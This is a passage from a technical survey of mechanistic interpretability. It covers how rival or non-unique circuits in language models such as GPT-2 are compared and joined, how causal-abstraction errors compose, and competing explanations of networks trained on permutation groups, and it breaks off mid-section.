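Chen and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines. It has three main assumptions:

- Removing an edge removes only the term that the edge adds to the residual stream. The proof ignores normalisation layers.
- The effects of edges on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
- On every prompt, the full model's preferred answer leads by some minimum margin, and each circuit's logits stay within half that margin of the full model's. The leading logit can then fall and another can rise without changing the answer.

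The proof divides the possible sums into small cells and counts them. Let the graph have $E$ removable edges, let each circuit keep $s$ of them, and let $B$ be the largest contribution of any edge. If the cells have width $\delta$ and we record $D$ numbers over all prompts, two circuits must fall in the same cell whenever

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

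The left side is the number of circuits, and the right side is the maximum number of cells they could occupy. Two circuits in the same cell have nearly the same effect on every prompt. If the circuits outnumber the cells by enough, at least one pair in the same cell also shares few edges.

However, two circuits in the same cell may both be wrong. In the example, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,1\}$ have the same sum and both fail. The third assumption excludes such cases by requiring the circuits to stay close to the full model, but this closeness is much of what one would want to prove.

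The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has $12 \times 13 = 156$ removable edges, and so at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if we record only one number per prompt and divide its range into two cells, 156 prompts give as many cells as there are possible circuits. Two circuits may still fall in the same cell, since a model responds similarly to similar prompts, but the counting argument no longer guarantees it. The second assumption is doubtful too, because a linear approximation works best for small changes, and the circuits in the experiments leave out about 96 percent of the edges.

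### Twenty circuits for one task

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that still work when every other edge is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On indirect object identification (IOI), this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100 percent accuracy. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of all the edges in the two circuits. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the paired circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 percent and were at least 91 percent accurate. The penalty explains only part of the low overlap, since the circuits from two IOI searches without it overlapped by just 18.5 percent.

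Established search methods were unstable too. ACDC tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output noticeably. It returned different circuits when the researchers changed the order of the attention heads within a layer. Edge Pruning, which learns a selection of edges by gradient descent, gave more similar circuits when optimised to match the model's whole output distribution than when optimised only to favour the right name. The least similar pair overlapped by 34 percent in the first case and 6.4 percent in the second. In the six-edge example, too, fewer circuits pass a stricter criterion.

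Yet some of the paper's results suggest that the IOI circuits are less separate than their overlap implies. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46.2 percent, about what guessing between two names would give. The remaining edges included all of the second circuit except the 96 shared edges. If the edges' contributions were positive and additive, this would mean that the second circuit fails without those 96 edges. Either the shared edges account for much of the performance of both circuits, or edges interact non-additively.

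Twenty searches with the penalty gave circuits that averaged 929 edges and had only 11 in common. Those 11 edges alone had an accuracy of over 90 percent, and three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and a late attention head to the output, had 86.7 percent. Overlap can therefore be tiny even if the shared edges account for most of the behaviour, because it counts every edge equally.

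Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not individually essential, because removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher. But removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so if the edges mattered only as parts of that path, removing a second would change nothing. They must also belong to other routes, and testing one edge at a time does not reveal this.

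When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, it found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80 percent. It did find accurate circuits when they split the prompts by name order and searched each group separately. The core may therefore be necessary only if one circuit has to handle both orders.

### One circuit with several mechanisms

A search returns a single circuit even if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing prompts from two tasks. One was addition and the other was entity binding, in which a model reads what each box contains and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B, these circuits had the following faithfulness:

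| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture performs well on both tasks, but 98 percent of its edges are in at least one of the single-task circuits. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful on a dataset and still be a union of two mechanisms.

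The researchers also compared variants of one task, such as IOI with two names and with three, by running each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs tested, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred, 0.55 where only one did, and 0.45 where neither did.

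### Different circuits with one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the opposite possibility, that circuits differ in structure while the computation stays the same. They used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should predict D. They grouped tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and built each prompt from a single band or from a mixture of the bands. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

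Circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5 percent on average, and two from different bands by 36.6 percent. Running only one search per band would have made it easy to attribute the whole difference between circuits to token frequency.

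Next, the researchers tested whether the edges found in only one band improved accuracy more on that band than on others. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others, while adding random edges raised it by 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the same band.

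The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. However, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring every search to find an edge is too strict if some edges can replace others. Keeping the edges that most searches find works better here, but it doesn't help when there is no core to find, as in the six-edge example, where no edge belongs to more than half of the minimal circuits.

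The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 percent of the time. This result is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, because swapping the whole state can carry over a finished answer, however the model computed it.

One result seems to favour specialisation, but the researchers attribute it to circuit size. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92.1 percent accuracy on common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands had only 71.7 percent on rare ones. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. On subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, circuits for common words transferred better to rare words than the reverse in four of the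 five models.

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and comparing the circuits revealed this difference. The main result applies only to edges between whole components, so rare and common tokens might still use different features inside the same attention head.

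#### Keeping an edge or keeping its source

Circuits can also seem more faithful than they are because of how researchers run them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes one edge from an attention head to a later MLP, source-level evaluation also keeps that head's edges to all other later components.

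Bayat Makou and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level and 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level for the edges common to all five conditions. The difference reached 0.85 in the largest model. Source-level evaluation can also make two circuits with different edges nearly identical if those edges start from the same components.

Overlap has a similar problem. The two IOI circuits that shared 4.1 percent of their edges shared 64.2 percent of their nodes. The node overlap is weak evidence that the circuits are alike, because each includes about 70 percent of all nodes, and random sets of that size would overlap by about 54 percent.

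### Shared parts that every task uses

If repeated searches find a common core, it may not be very specific to the behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they selected the 10 percent of units with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. They ran the procedure separately with neurons as units and with attention heads and MLP blocks as units. The figures below are for effects estimated with integrated gradients.

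| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's (mean) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the circuits of two tasks | 0.62 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 models | At most 0.19, except for two related sets of science questions |

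Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task, while neuron circuits were task-specific but varied from prompt to prompt. SAE latents, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

Some of the overlap in the Gemma models arises because there are few MLP blocks to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10 percent of the model's components has about 24 nodes, nearly all of which turned out to be MLP blocks. Any two circuits of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, but this is no reason to think the two tasks use the same algorithm.

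The circuits found also depended heavily on the search method. For the same task, circuits from integrated gradients and circuits from relevance patching had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits from integrated gradients for different tasks had a higher average overlap, 0.56. Agreement between two runs of one method may therefore reflect the method more than the model.

The units that recur across prompts may not be the ones that produce the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 latents recurred in at least half of the IOI circuits, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top latents lowered the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

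### Deciding whether two circuits are one mechanism

For two circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, we can proceed as follows:

1. Evaluate both with the same graph, ablation and score, keeping only the selected edges. Measure the size of the model's preference as well as its accuracy.
2. Repeat each search with new prompts and random seeds, and with a second method. The overlap between repeated runs is the baseline for judging any other overlap.
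3. Run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other. If either fails, group the prompts by template, or by which edges matter most for each, and search every group separately.
4. Collect the edges that most searches find. Run this core alone, then ablate it in the full model, both on the behaviour and on an unrelated task.
5. Ablate the edges that only the first circuit contains, then those that only the second contains, then both sets together.
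6. Measure what each of these sets contributes in an ordinary run, with nothing ablated.

Step 4 should not rely on the ablation alone. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that models scored poorly without the selected circuit no matter which search method had chosen it, even though the circuits differed in quality.

Step 6 is necessary because other components can compensate for an ablation. Suppose $\{3,2,2\}$ contributed nothing until we removed $\{4,3\}$, and then contributed 7. Removing either circuit alone would still be harmless, and removing both would still cause a failure. Chen and colleagues say their circuits are active during normal operation, but running a circuit with everything else set to zero cannot confirm this, because the zeroing could activate a backup.

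The results then suggest how to describe the two circuits:

| Result | Description |
|---|---|
| The core works alone, and the other edges are interchangeable | One mechanism, with the core as its best-supported part |
| There is no core, both circuits are normally active, and the model fails only without both | Parallel routes, so the combined explanation needs their union |
| One circuit is inactive until we ablate the other | A main route and a backup |
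| Each circuit fails on the other's prompts | Probably separate mechanisms for different inputs |

Parallel routes may still use different algorithms. In IOI, for example, one route could track which name appears twice while the other tracks the position of the name that appears once. To test this, we would swap each route's activations between prompts where the two algorithms predict different answers.

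If only one circuit works on the other's prompts, as in most of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, it may just be the larger one. We can add its extra edges to the smaller circuit and test again on both sets of prompts. If accuracy improves about equally on both, the smaller circuit was probably an incomplete version of the same mechanism. If accuracy improves only on the prompts where the smaller circuit failed, those prompts probably need an additional mechanism.

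## Joining explanations that cover different inputs or different parts

When two explanations hold for different prompts, combining them requires a rule for choosing which one applies to each prompt. When they cover different layers, it requires a rule for converting the earlier explanation's output into the later one's input. Researchers have tried choosing explanations by input in language models, but work on joining explanations across layers is mostly mathematical so far.

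### Assigning each input to one explanation

Pîslar and colleagues define a combine operation for causal models that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. It divides the possible inputs into groups $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$, one for each model. If an input belongs to $\Delta_j$, the variables of model $j$ compute their values as usual and the variables of every other model take an empty value, $\varnothing$. So if $V$ is an intermediate variable of model $j$ with mechanism $F_V$, its mechanism in the combined model is

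$$F^*_V = \begin{cases} F_V & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The output uses the mechanism of whichever model the input belongs to. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up rule for adding $x$, $y$ and $z$:

| Inputs | Intermediate variable | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 3$ | $P_1 = x+y$ | $P_1+z$ | $(2,5,4)$: $P_1=7$, output 11 |
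| $3 < x \le 6$ | $P_2 = y+z$ | $x+P_2$ | $(5,5,4)$: $P_2=9$, output 14 |
| $x > 6$ | $P_3 = x+y+z$ | $P_3$ | $(8,5,4)$: $P_3=17$, output 17 |

The model in the last row is trivial. Its only variable is the answer, so it makes no claim about the steps in between. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs outside the trivial model's group:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

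If each number runs from 1 to 10, 400 of the 1,000 inputs have $x > 6$, so the strength here is 0.6. Strength counts inputs, not how much the explanation claims about each one, so a model that only locates $x$ scores as high as one that locates $x+y$.

### Choosing the groups

In practice we don't know in advance which inputs suit which model. Pîslar and colleagues use distributed alignment search to find a subspace for each model separately, then build an evaluation graph for each model to record how well it does on every pair of inputs. Each input is a node, and every pair allows two swaps, since either input can be the base. The edge between two inputs has weight 1 if both swaps give the predicted output, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The average weight over all pairs is the model's IIA. For 1,000 inputs, one graph summarises 999,000 swaps.

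A greedy algorithm then forms the groups, given a minimum IIA, $\lambda$:

1. For each model, rank the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the average edge weight within the group stays at or above $\lambda$.
3. Give the model with the largest group those inputs, and remove them from every graph.
4. Repeat with the inputs that remain. When no model can take any more, leave the rest to the trivial model.

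The worked example has eight inputs and sets $\lambda$ to 0.4. One model covers five inputs with an IIA of 0.45. The other has no successful swaps among the remaining three, so the trivial model covers those, and the strength is 5/8.

The threshold $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between strength and IIA. With $\lambda = 1$, one failed swap keeps an input out of a group. Lowering $\lambda$ lets in more inputs, but some of them may not fit at all. Suppose 90 inputs pass every swap with one another, and we add ten that fail every swap. The average weight is then $(90\times89)/(100\times99) = 0.81$, so at a threshold of 0.8 all 100 would count as explained by the combined model. The number of failed swaps per input is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

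### Results in GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on two versions of GPT-2 small, one fine-tuned to add three numbers and the other to evaluate Boolean expressions. For addition, they studied layer 7, where no explanation with a partial sum had fitted all inputs. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combined models had greater strength than the models they were made from, and the combination of all the models had the greatest. At 0.8, combining made no difference.

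More than one of these models can be true of the same input. For example, if a layer holds $x+y$ and $z$ separately, a model that locates $x+y$ and a model that locates $z$ are both true. The combine operation still assigns the input to only one of them, which is not evidence against the other. A single model with both variables would be a stronger hypothesis, which we could test by swapping both variables in the same run.

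Each input in the second task is a Boolean expression that joins two truth values, $X$ and $Y$, by "and" or "or". A "not" may appear before $X$, before $Y$ and before the whole expression, which gives 64 possible inputs. At layer 10, no single model covered more than half of them with perfect IIA. Two combinations did better, and both included a model for whether there is a "not" before $X$. Combining it with a model for the value of $X$ after that "not" raised coverage to 75 percent, and combining it with a model for the value of $X$ after both that "not" and the outer one raised coverage to 88 percent.

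### When perfect accuracy is easy to get

On this task, a subspace that has no effect on the output can still cover 50 percent of inputs with perfect IIA. Suppose someone claims that such a subspace carries whether there is a "not" before $X$. If that were true, swapping the subspace's value between any two of the 32 inputs with that "not" would leave the output unchanged, because both inputs have the same value. The output does stay unchanged, but only because the subspace has no effect on it. The single models in the experiment did no better than this.

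Two uninformative subspaces can cover every input. On half of the inputs, the second operand determines the result, as in "$X$ and false", which is false whatever $X$ is. A "not" before $X$ makes no difference on these 32 inputs, so the useless subspace passes every swap among them. On the other 32, the answer always equals the value of $X$ after both its own "not" and the outer one, so a subspace that carries only the final answer passes every swap for that variable. Together the two subspaces reach a strength of 1 with perfect IIA, although neither shows that the network computed an intermediate variable.

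The GPT-2 results may not have arisen this way. Pîslar and colleagues learned each subspace from swaps over the whole task, so each is unlikely to be completely inert. But layer 10 is close to the end of a 12-layer model, where the answer may already be present. A fair test would be to run the same greedy algorithm on a random subspace and on a subspace trained to carry only the answer, then report how much coverage the real explanations add. It would also help to count how many swaps in each group should change the output.

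This problem also occurs with real facts. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a similar graph to study a subspace that should carry the language of a city in Llama 3.1 8B. Its overall IIA was 14.3 percent, but within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities it was about 98 percent. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should not change the answer, so a high score there means little. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

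### Swaps between groups

The greedy algorithm averages only over swaps between inputs in the same group. If two models divide the inputs evenly, about half of all pairs have one input in each group, and these pairs don't count towards either model's score. The combined model also makes no usable prediction for them, because the variable we want to swap has the value $\varnothing$ on the source input, and the base run cannot add $\varnothing$ to a number.

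These swaps can be the most informative. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ is true or false. They found a subspace in layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded and found two groups, one where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, so the answer was $o_3$, and one where it was true, so the answer was always true. IIA was high within each group and low between them.

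A subspace that carries only $o_3$ would produce this pattern. It would pass every swap within either group, but would pass a swap between groups only when $o_3$ is true in the source. If each $o$ is true half the time, 3/8 of pairs cross between groups and half of those pass, so the expected IIA is $5/8 + 3/8\times1/2 = 0.81$, close to the measured value. A combined model that assigned each group its own explanation would have scored perfectly and hidden the missing variable. Li and colleagues instead added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a variable, found it elsewhere in the network and repeated the procedure on it.

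### Joining explanations in different units

The models Pîslar and colleagues combined all use subspaces of the residual stream at one layer, but their definition requires only that the inputs and outputs match. We can therefore use an explanation in terms of directions for one group of inputs and an explanation in terms of neurons for another.

Joining explanations that cover different inputs is useful for the toy network $y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, because each decomposition gives a simple rule for some of the inputs. The direction rule, $y = 2a$, holds only where $a \ge |b|$. Where just one neuron is on, the output is that neuron's activation.

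However, the choice of rule cannot depend on the original input alone. Swapping $u$ between two inputs in the direction rule's range can produce a state outside that range, such as $a=1$ with $b=2$, where the rule predicts 2 but the network outputs 3. If we choose the rule again after the swap, we use the one active neuron, whose value is 3, and the prediction is correct. Choosing again also handles swaps between groups, but the explanation must then keep track of $b$ as well, since $b$ helps determine which rule applies.

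In a language model, the condition for choosing between explanations could use different units from the explanations themselves. Li and colleagues tested this on a task in which Gemma 2 2B reads about ten people, each filling a container with a drink, and then has to name one of them. The hypothesis that the model retrieves the name by its position in the list held for only 24 percent of pairs when they required swaps in both directions to succeed. It worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but badly for those in the middle.

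Classifiers were then trained to predict whether the hypothesis would hold for an unseen input. The inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position had an IIA of 90 percent, compared with 98 percent for one that used SAE latents. So latents can specify which inputs an explanation in terms of whole activation vectors covers, although a list of positions is easier for a person to check.

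Testing on unseen inputs also protects against overfitting, which is a risk when researchers choose groups after seeing the scores. Pîslar and colleagues trained each Boolean alignment on 4,096 examples. Since 64 inputs form only 4,096 ordered pairs, many of the swaps in the evaluation graph had probably appeared in training.

Luck alone would not produce groups as large as those found in GPT-2. If 80 percent of pairs passed and the failures fell at random, the largest group with no failing pairs among the 64 inputs would usually contain about 18 inputs. The groups must therefore follow some structure, but that structure could just be that the variable doesn't matter on those inputs. Testing on new inputs from the same task won't reveal this, so the baseline that uses uninformative subspaces is needed even with a held-out test.

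### Handing a result from neurons to latents

Suppose two explanations cover different layers on the same inputs. One describes neurons in early layers that compute whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The other starts from a latent for "plural subject" in a later layer and traces its effect on the verb. Both explanations have a variable called "plural", but the shared name doesn't show that they are the same variable.

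We need a translation from the neurons to the latent. For example, suppose the neurons add 3 to the latent's input when the subject is plural and 0.5 when it is singular, other parts of the network add $r$, and the latent is active when its input exceeds 2. The two explanations agree on plural subjects when $r > -1$ and on singular subjects when $r \le 1.5$, so the translation holds for both only when $-1 < r \le 1.5$. If $r$ were 2 in questions, the latent would be active even with a singular subject, and the later explanation would get the wrong starting value although the neurons had added 0.5 as expected.

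Matching the latents of two dictionaries does not solve this, because the units on the two sides differ in type and layer. We can test the translation directly by swapping the neurons' activations between a singular and a plural sentence and checking whether the latent changes as predicted. We should use varied sentences, because $r$ may depend on the context.

### Embedding detailed models in a coarser one

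*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) gives a general framework for joining models like these. Ordinary causal abstraction requires every variable of the coarse model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. A causal embedding drops this requirement, so several detailed models can each describe a different part of the same coarse model.

Their example is an ecosystem. The coarse model has variables for predators, human hunters, deer and squirrels. One detailed model includes humans, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another includes wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. To embed the second in the coarse model, we add wolves and eagles to get predators, and red deer and fallow deer to get deer. The two detailed models then have deer and squirrels in common, although only the second separates deer by species.

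An embedding has to preserve the causal graph among the variables it maps. If one of these variables affects another in the detailed model, either directly or only through unmapped variables, there must be a corresponding path in the coarse model, and vice versa. The same goes for common causes. A separate condition concerns the numbers. For a set $X$ of mapped variables that we intervene on and a set $Y$ that we observe, the error of the embedding is

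$$e = \max_{X,\,Y}\; D\big(\text{translate, then intervene};\ \text{intervene, then translate}\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two predicted distributions of $Y$. If $e = 0$, the embedding is consistent. Preserving the graph guarantees that some coarse model with zero error exists, but not that the one we wrote down is it. The reverse also fails, because a coarse model can get all the numbers right while missing a causal link.

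Schooltink and Zennaro use embeddings to state the multi-resolution causal marginal problem. Given several models at different levels of detail, and maps from their variables to a common set, the task is to find every joint model over that set that is consistent with all the given models. They prove that a coarse model is a solution if every detailed model has a consistent embedding in it. For a neuron explanation and a latent explanation, the coarse model could be "words → plural subject → plural verb", with the neurons embedded in the first link and the latents in the second.

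Their theorem also requires every variable in the detailed models to have a counterpart in the coarse one. Explanations of neural networks usually leave out most of the network, so we have to check separately that the omitted parts don't matter. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten systems with known explanations. Only causal measures that also intervened on the omitted variables reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones.

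### Two correct parts and a wrong whole

The marginal problem may have more than one solution. In the ecosystem, neither detailed model includes both hunters and predators, so neither predicts what happens when both change. Schooltink and Zennaro give a simpler case, with one model for $X \to Y$ and another for $Y \to Z$. Both models can fit perfectly without determining how $Z$ depends on $X$ and $Y$ together. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the joint model is unique if at least one embedding constrains every causal link and every common cause.

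Joining explanations of two parts of a network can give a wrong result. Suppose an early layer copies $x$ to $y$, and the output is $z = 2y - x$, where $x$ reaches the output by a separate path and is 0 on average. The first explanation, $y = x$, is exactly right. The second comes from setting $y$ to various values and averaging the output over inputs. This gives $z = 2y$, which is right as an average. Joining the two gives $z = 2x$, but the network computes $z = x$.

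*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) shows by counterexample that an explanation can have zero error from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$, yet a nonzero error from $X$ to $Z$. The two links come from different interventions, and neither contains information about how the effects depend on each other.

In this example, comparing single runs shows the error. Setting $y$ to 1 gives an output of 1 when $x=1$ and 3 when $x=-1$, so $z = 2y$ is wrong on both runs.

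Lorenz and Tull give a condition that we can use to find such paths without running the network. It concerns their stricter standard for abstractions, which matches each mechanism in the explanation to its own piece of the network. For a deterministic network, an abstraction that also gets the intermediate variables right meets this standard if every path in the network from the activations that stand for one variable to those that stand for another passes through the activations for the second variable's direct causes. In the example, $x$ has a path to $z$ that avoids $y$, so the condition fails.

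This condition is hard to meet in transformers because the residual stream carries information past every block. If the shared variable is a single latent or a small subspace, information can bypass it through the rest of the stream. We can either add this bypass to the explanation as a direct link from $x$ to $z$, or hold the shared variable fixed, change everything else that comes from the early layers, and check that the output stays the same. The path still exists under the second option, so the check supports only the claim that the bypass has no effect on the inputs tested.

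### What the shared variable must keep

The shared variable also has to be detailed enough for the later explanation. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, consider a chain $A \to B \to C$ and ask when we can merge several values of $B$ into one without breaking the chain. Unless the two links happen to compensate for each other, at least one of these conditions must hold:

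- The merged values all have the same effect on $C$.
- Once we know the merged value of $B$, knowing $A$ does not help to predict which of the original values $B$ has.

Let $B$ be an activation with possible values 0, 1 and 3, and suppose that the early explanation only distinguishes "off" (0) from "on" (1 or 3). If later layers only check whether $B$ is positive, this loses nothing important. If they use its size, "on" is too coarse, unless $A$ determines only whether $B$ is on and something unrelated determines whether it is 1 or 3. In that case, the joined explanation predicts the right probabilities for $C$, but not the value of $C$ in a particular run. Interchange interventions compare particular runs, so an explanation that has to pass them should meet the first condition, that later layers only check whether $B$ is positive.

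To choose the shared variable, we can start with the later explanation and list which differences in its input change its output. Then we check that the earlier explanation predicts all of those differences. For example, if the neuron explanation predicts only whether a latent is active, but the circuit of latents depends on how active it is, we need a more detailed neuron explanation that also predicts how active the latent is before we can join the two.

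### How errors add up

Few explanations of real networks hold perfectly. Suppose that the early part and the later part each hold on 90 percent of the same interventions, and that the translation between them is exact. Each part then fails on 10 percent. If they never fail together, both hold on 80 percent. If they always fail together, both hold on 90 percent. Independent failures would give 81 percent. For parts with failure rates $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

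$$1 - \sum_i e_i \;\le\; \text{share on which all hold} \;\le\; 1 - \max_i e_i$$

If five parts each hold on 90 percent of interventions, all five are guaranteed to hold together on only 50 percent, or on 59 percent if their failures are independent. An imperfect translation counts as another part. If it fails on 5 percent of interventions, the lower limit for the original pair falls from 80 percent to 75 percent.

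The formula applies only if we score both explanations under the same interventions. Researchers usually test an early explanation by swapping early activations and a later one by swapping later activations. Two scores of 90 percent from these separate tests guarantee nothing about the joined explanation, because the early swaps may put the network in states that never came up when the later explanation was tested, and the later explanation could fail on all of them. We instead have to make the early swaps, record the shared variable, and score both parts on those runs.

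Scoring only the final output is not enough, because errors can cancel. If the shared variable is binary, the early part may predict the wrong value and the later part may draw the wrong conclusion from it, making the output right by accident. In the extreme case, both parts could fail on the same 10 percent of interventions and the output would still be correct every time. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about IIA, which checks only outputs and so can be perfect even when intermediate variables are wrong.

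Errors also build up when we simplify one explanation several times, for instance from neurons to latents and then to a few named variables. Whether small errors at each step guarantee a small total error depends on how we measure error. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) describe a model in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. They remove the influence of one and then the other, and compare predictions for the case where both are on their highest setting. Measured by KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the final model's error relative to the original is 1.52, more than twice their sum. They show that with this measure, the total error can be arbitrarily large even if both steps have tiny errors.

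They propose a different measure, for which the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors of the steps. In the same example, it gives errors of 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 for the whole. The same is true of the share of wrong outputs. If the network and the neuron explanation disagree on 10 percent of interventions, and the neuron explanation and a coarser version disagree on another 10 percent, the network and the coarser version can disagree on at most 20 percent. As with joined parts, this holds only if all the comparisons use the same interventions.

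## Replacing rival explanations with a more general one

When two explanations cover the same inputs and neurons, we can either join them or look for a third explanation that implies the correct parts of both. The best-studied examples are small networks trained on group operations, such as combining permutations or adding hours on a clock. Researchers published competing explanations of these networks and later developed more general ones that covered them.

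### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. One member, the identity, leaves any member it is combined with unchanged, and each member has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 11 form a group under addition modulo 12, where $10+5=3$. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, $S_5$, where $xy$ means "apply $y$, then $x$" and the order usually matters.

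A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. In addition modulo 6, $\{0,3\}$ is a subgroup. Adding a fixed number to each of its members gives a coset, and the cosets $\{0,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,5\}$ divide up the group. In $S_5$, the 24 permutations that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup. Multiplying them all on the left by a fixed permutation gives a left coset, whose members all send the object in place 5 to the same destination. Multiplying on the right gives a right coset, whose members all bring the object from the same starting place to place 5.

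A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$. For addition modulo 12, we can assign each number $n$ a rotation by $30n$ degrees. Rotating by 300° (for 10) and then by 150° (for 5) is the same as rotating by 90° (for 3). For $S_5$, we can use the 5×5 matrices that reorder five coordinates. They all leave the vector $(1,1,1,1,1)$ unchanged, and removing that direction leaves 4×4 matrices called the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Both the standard and sign representations are irreducible, which means they do not split into smaller representations.

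### Multiplying permutations with matrices

These networks have one hidden layer. Each neuron computes $\text{ReLU}[L(x)+R(y)]$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs and $L$ and $R$ are learned functions. For each possible answer $z$, the neuron adds this value times a learned weight $U(z)$ to the answer's score. $S_5$ has 14,400 input pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the network trains on 40 percent of the pairs and must complete the rest of the multiplication table.

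Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply representation matrices:

1. The embeddings turn $x$ and $y$ into $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. The output layer scores each answer $z$ by the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With the clock rotations and the inputs 10 and 5, the answer 3 scores 2, the answer 4 scores 1.73 and the answer 9 scores −2.

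In their main network, the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, which were exactly the 16 entries of the standard representation and the one entry of the sign representation. The traces of the two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden layer made the network perform worse than random guessing.

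This account did not explain how a layer of ReLUs multiplies two matrices, or why networks learn some representations more often than others. Multiplying each matrix in the standard representation by the permutation's sign gives another 4×4 representation, and Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to be equally likely to learn either one. Across 50 training runs, the networks learned the standard one much more often.

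### Multiplying permutations with cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task with the same architecture and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation. They concluded that neurons detect cosets.

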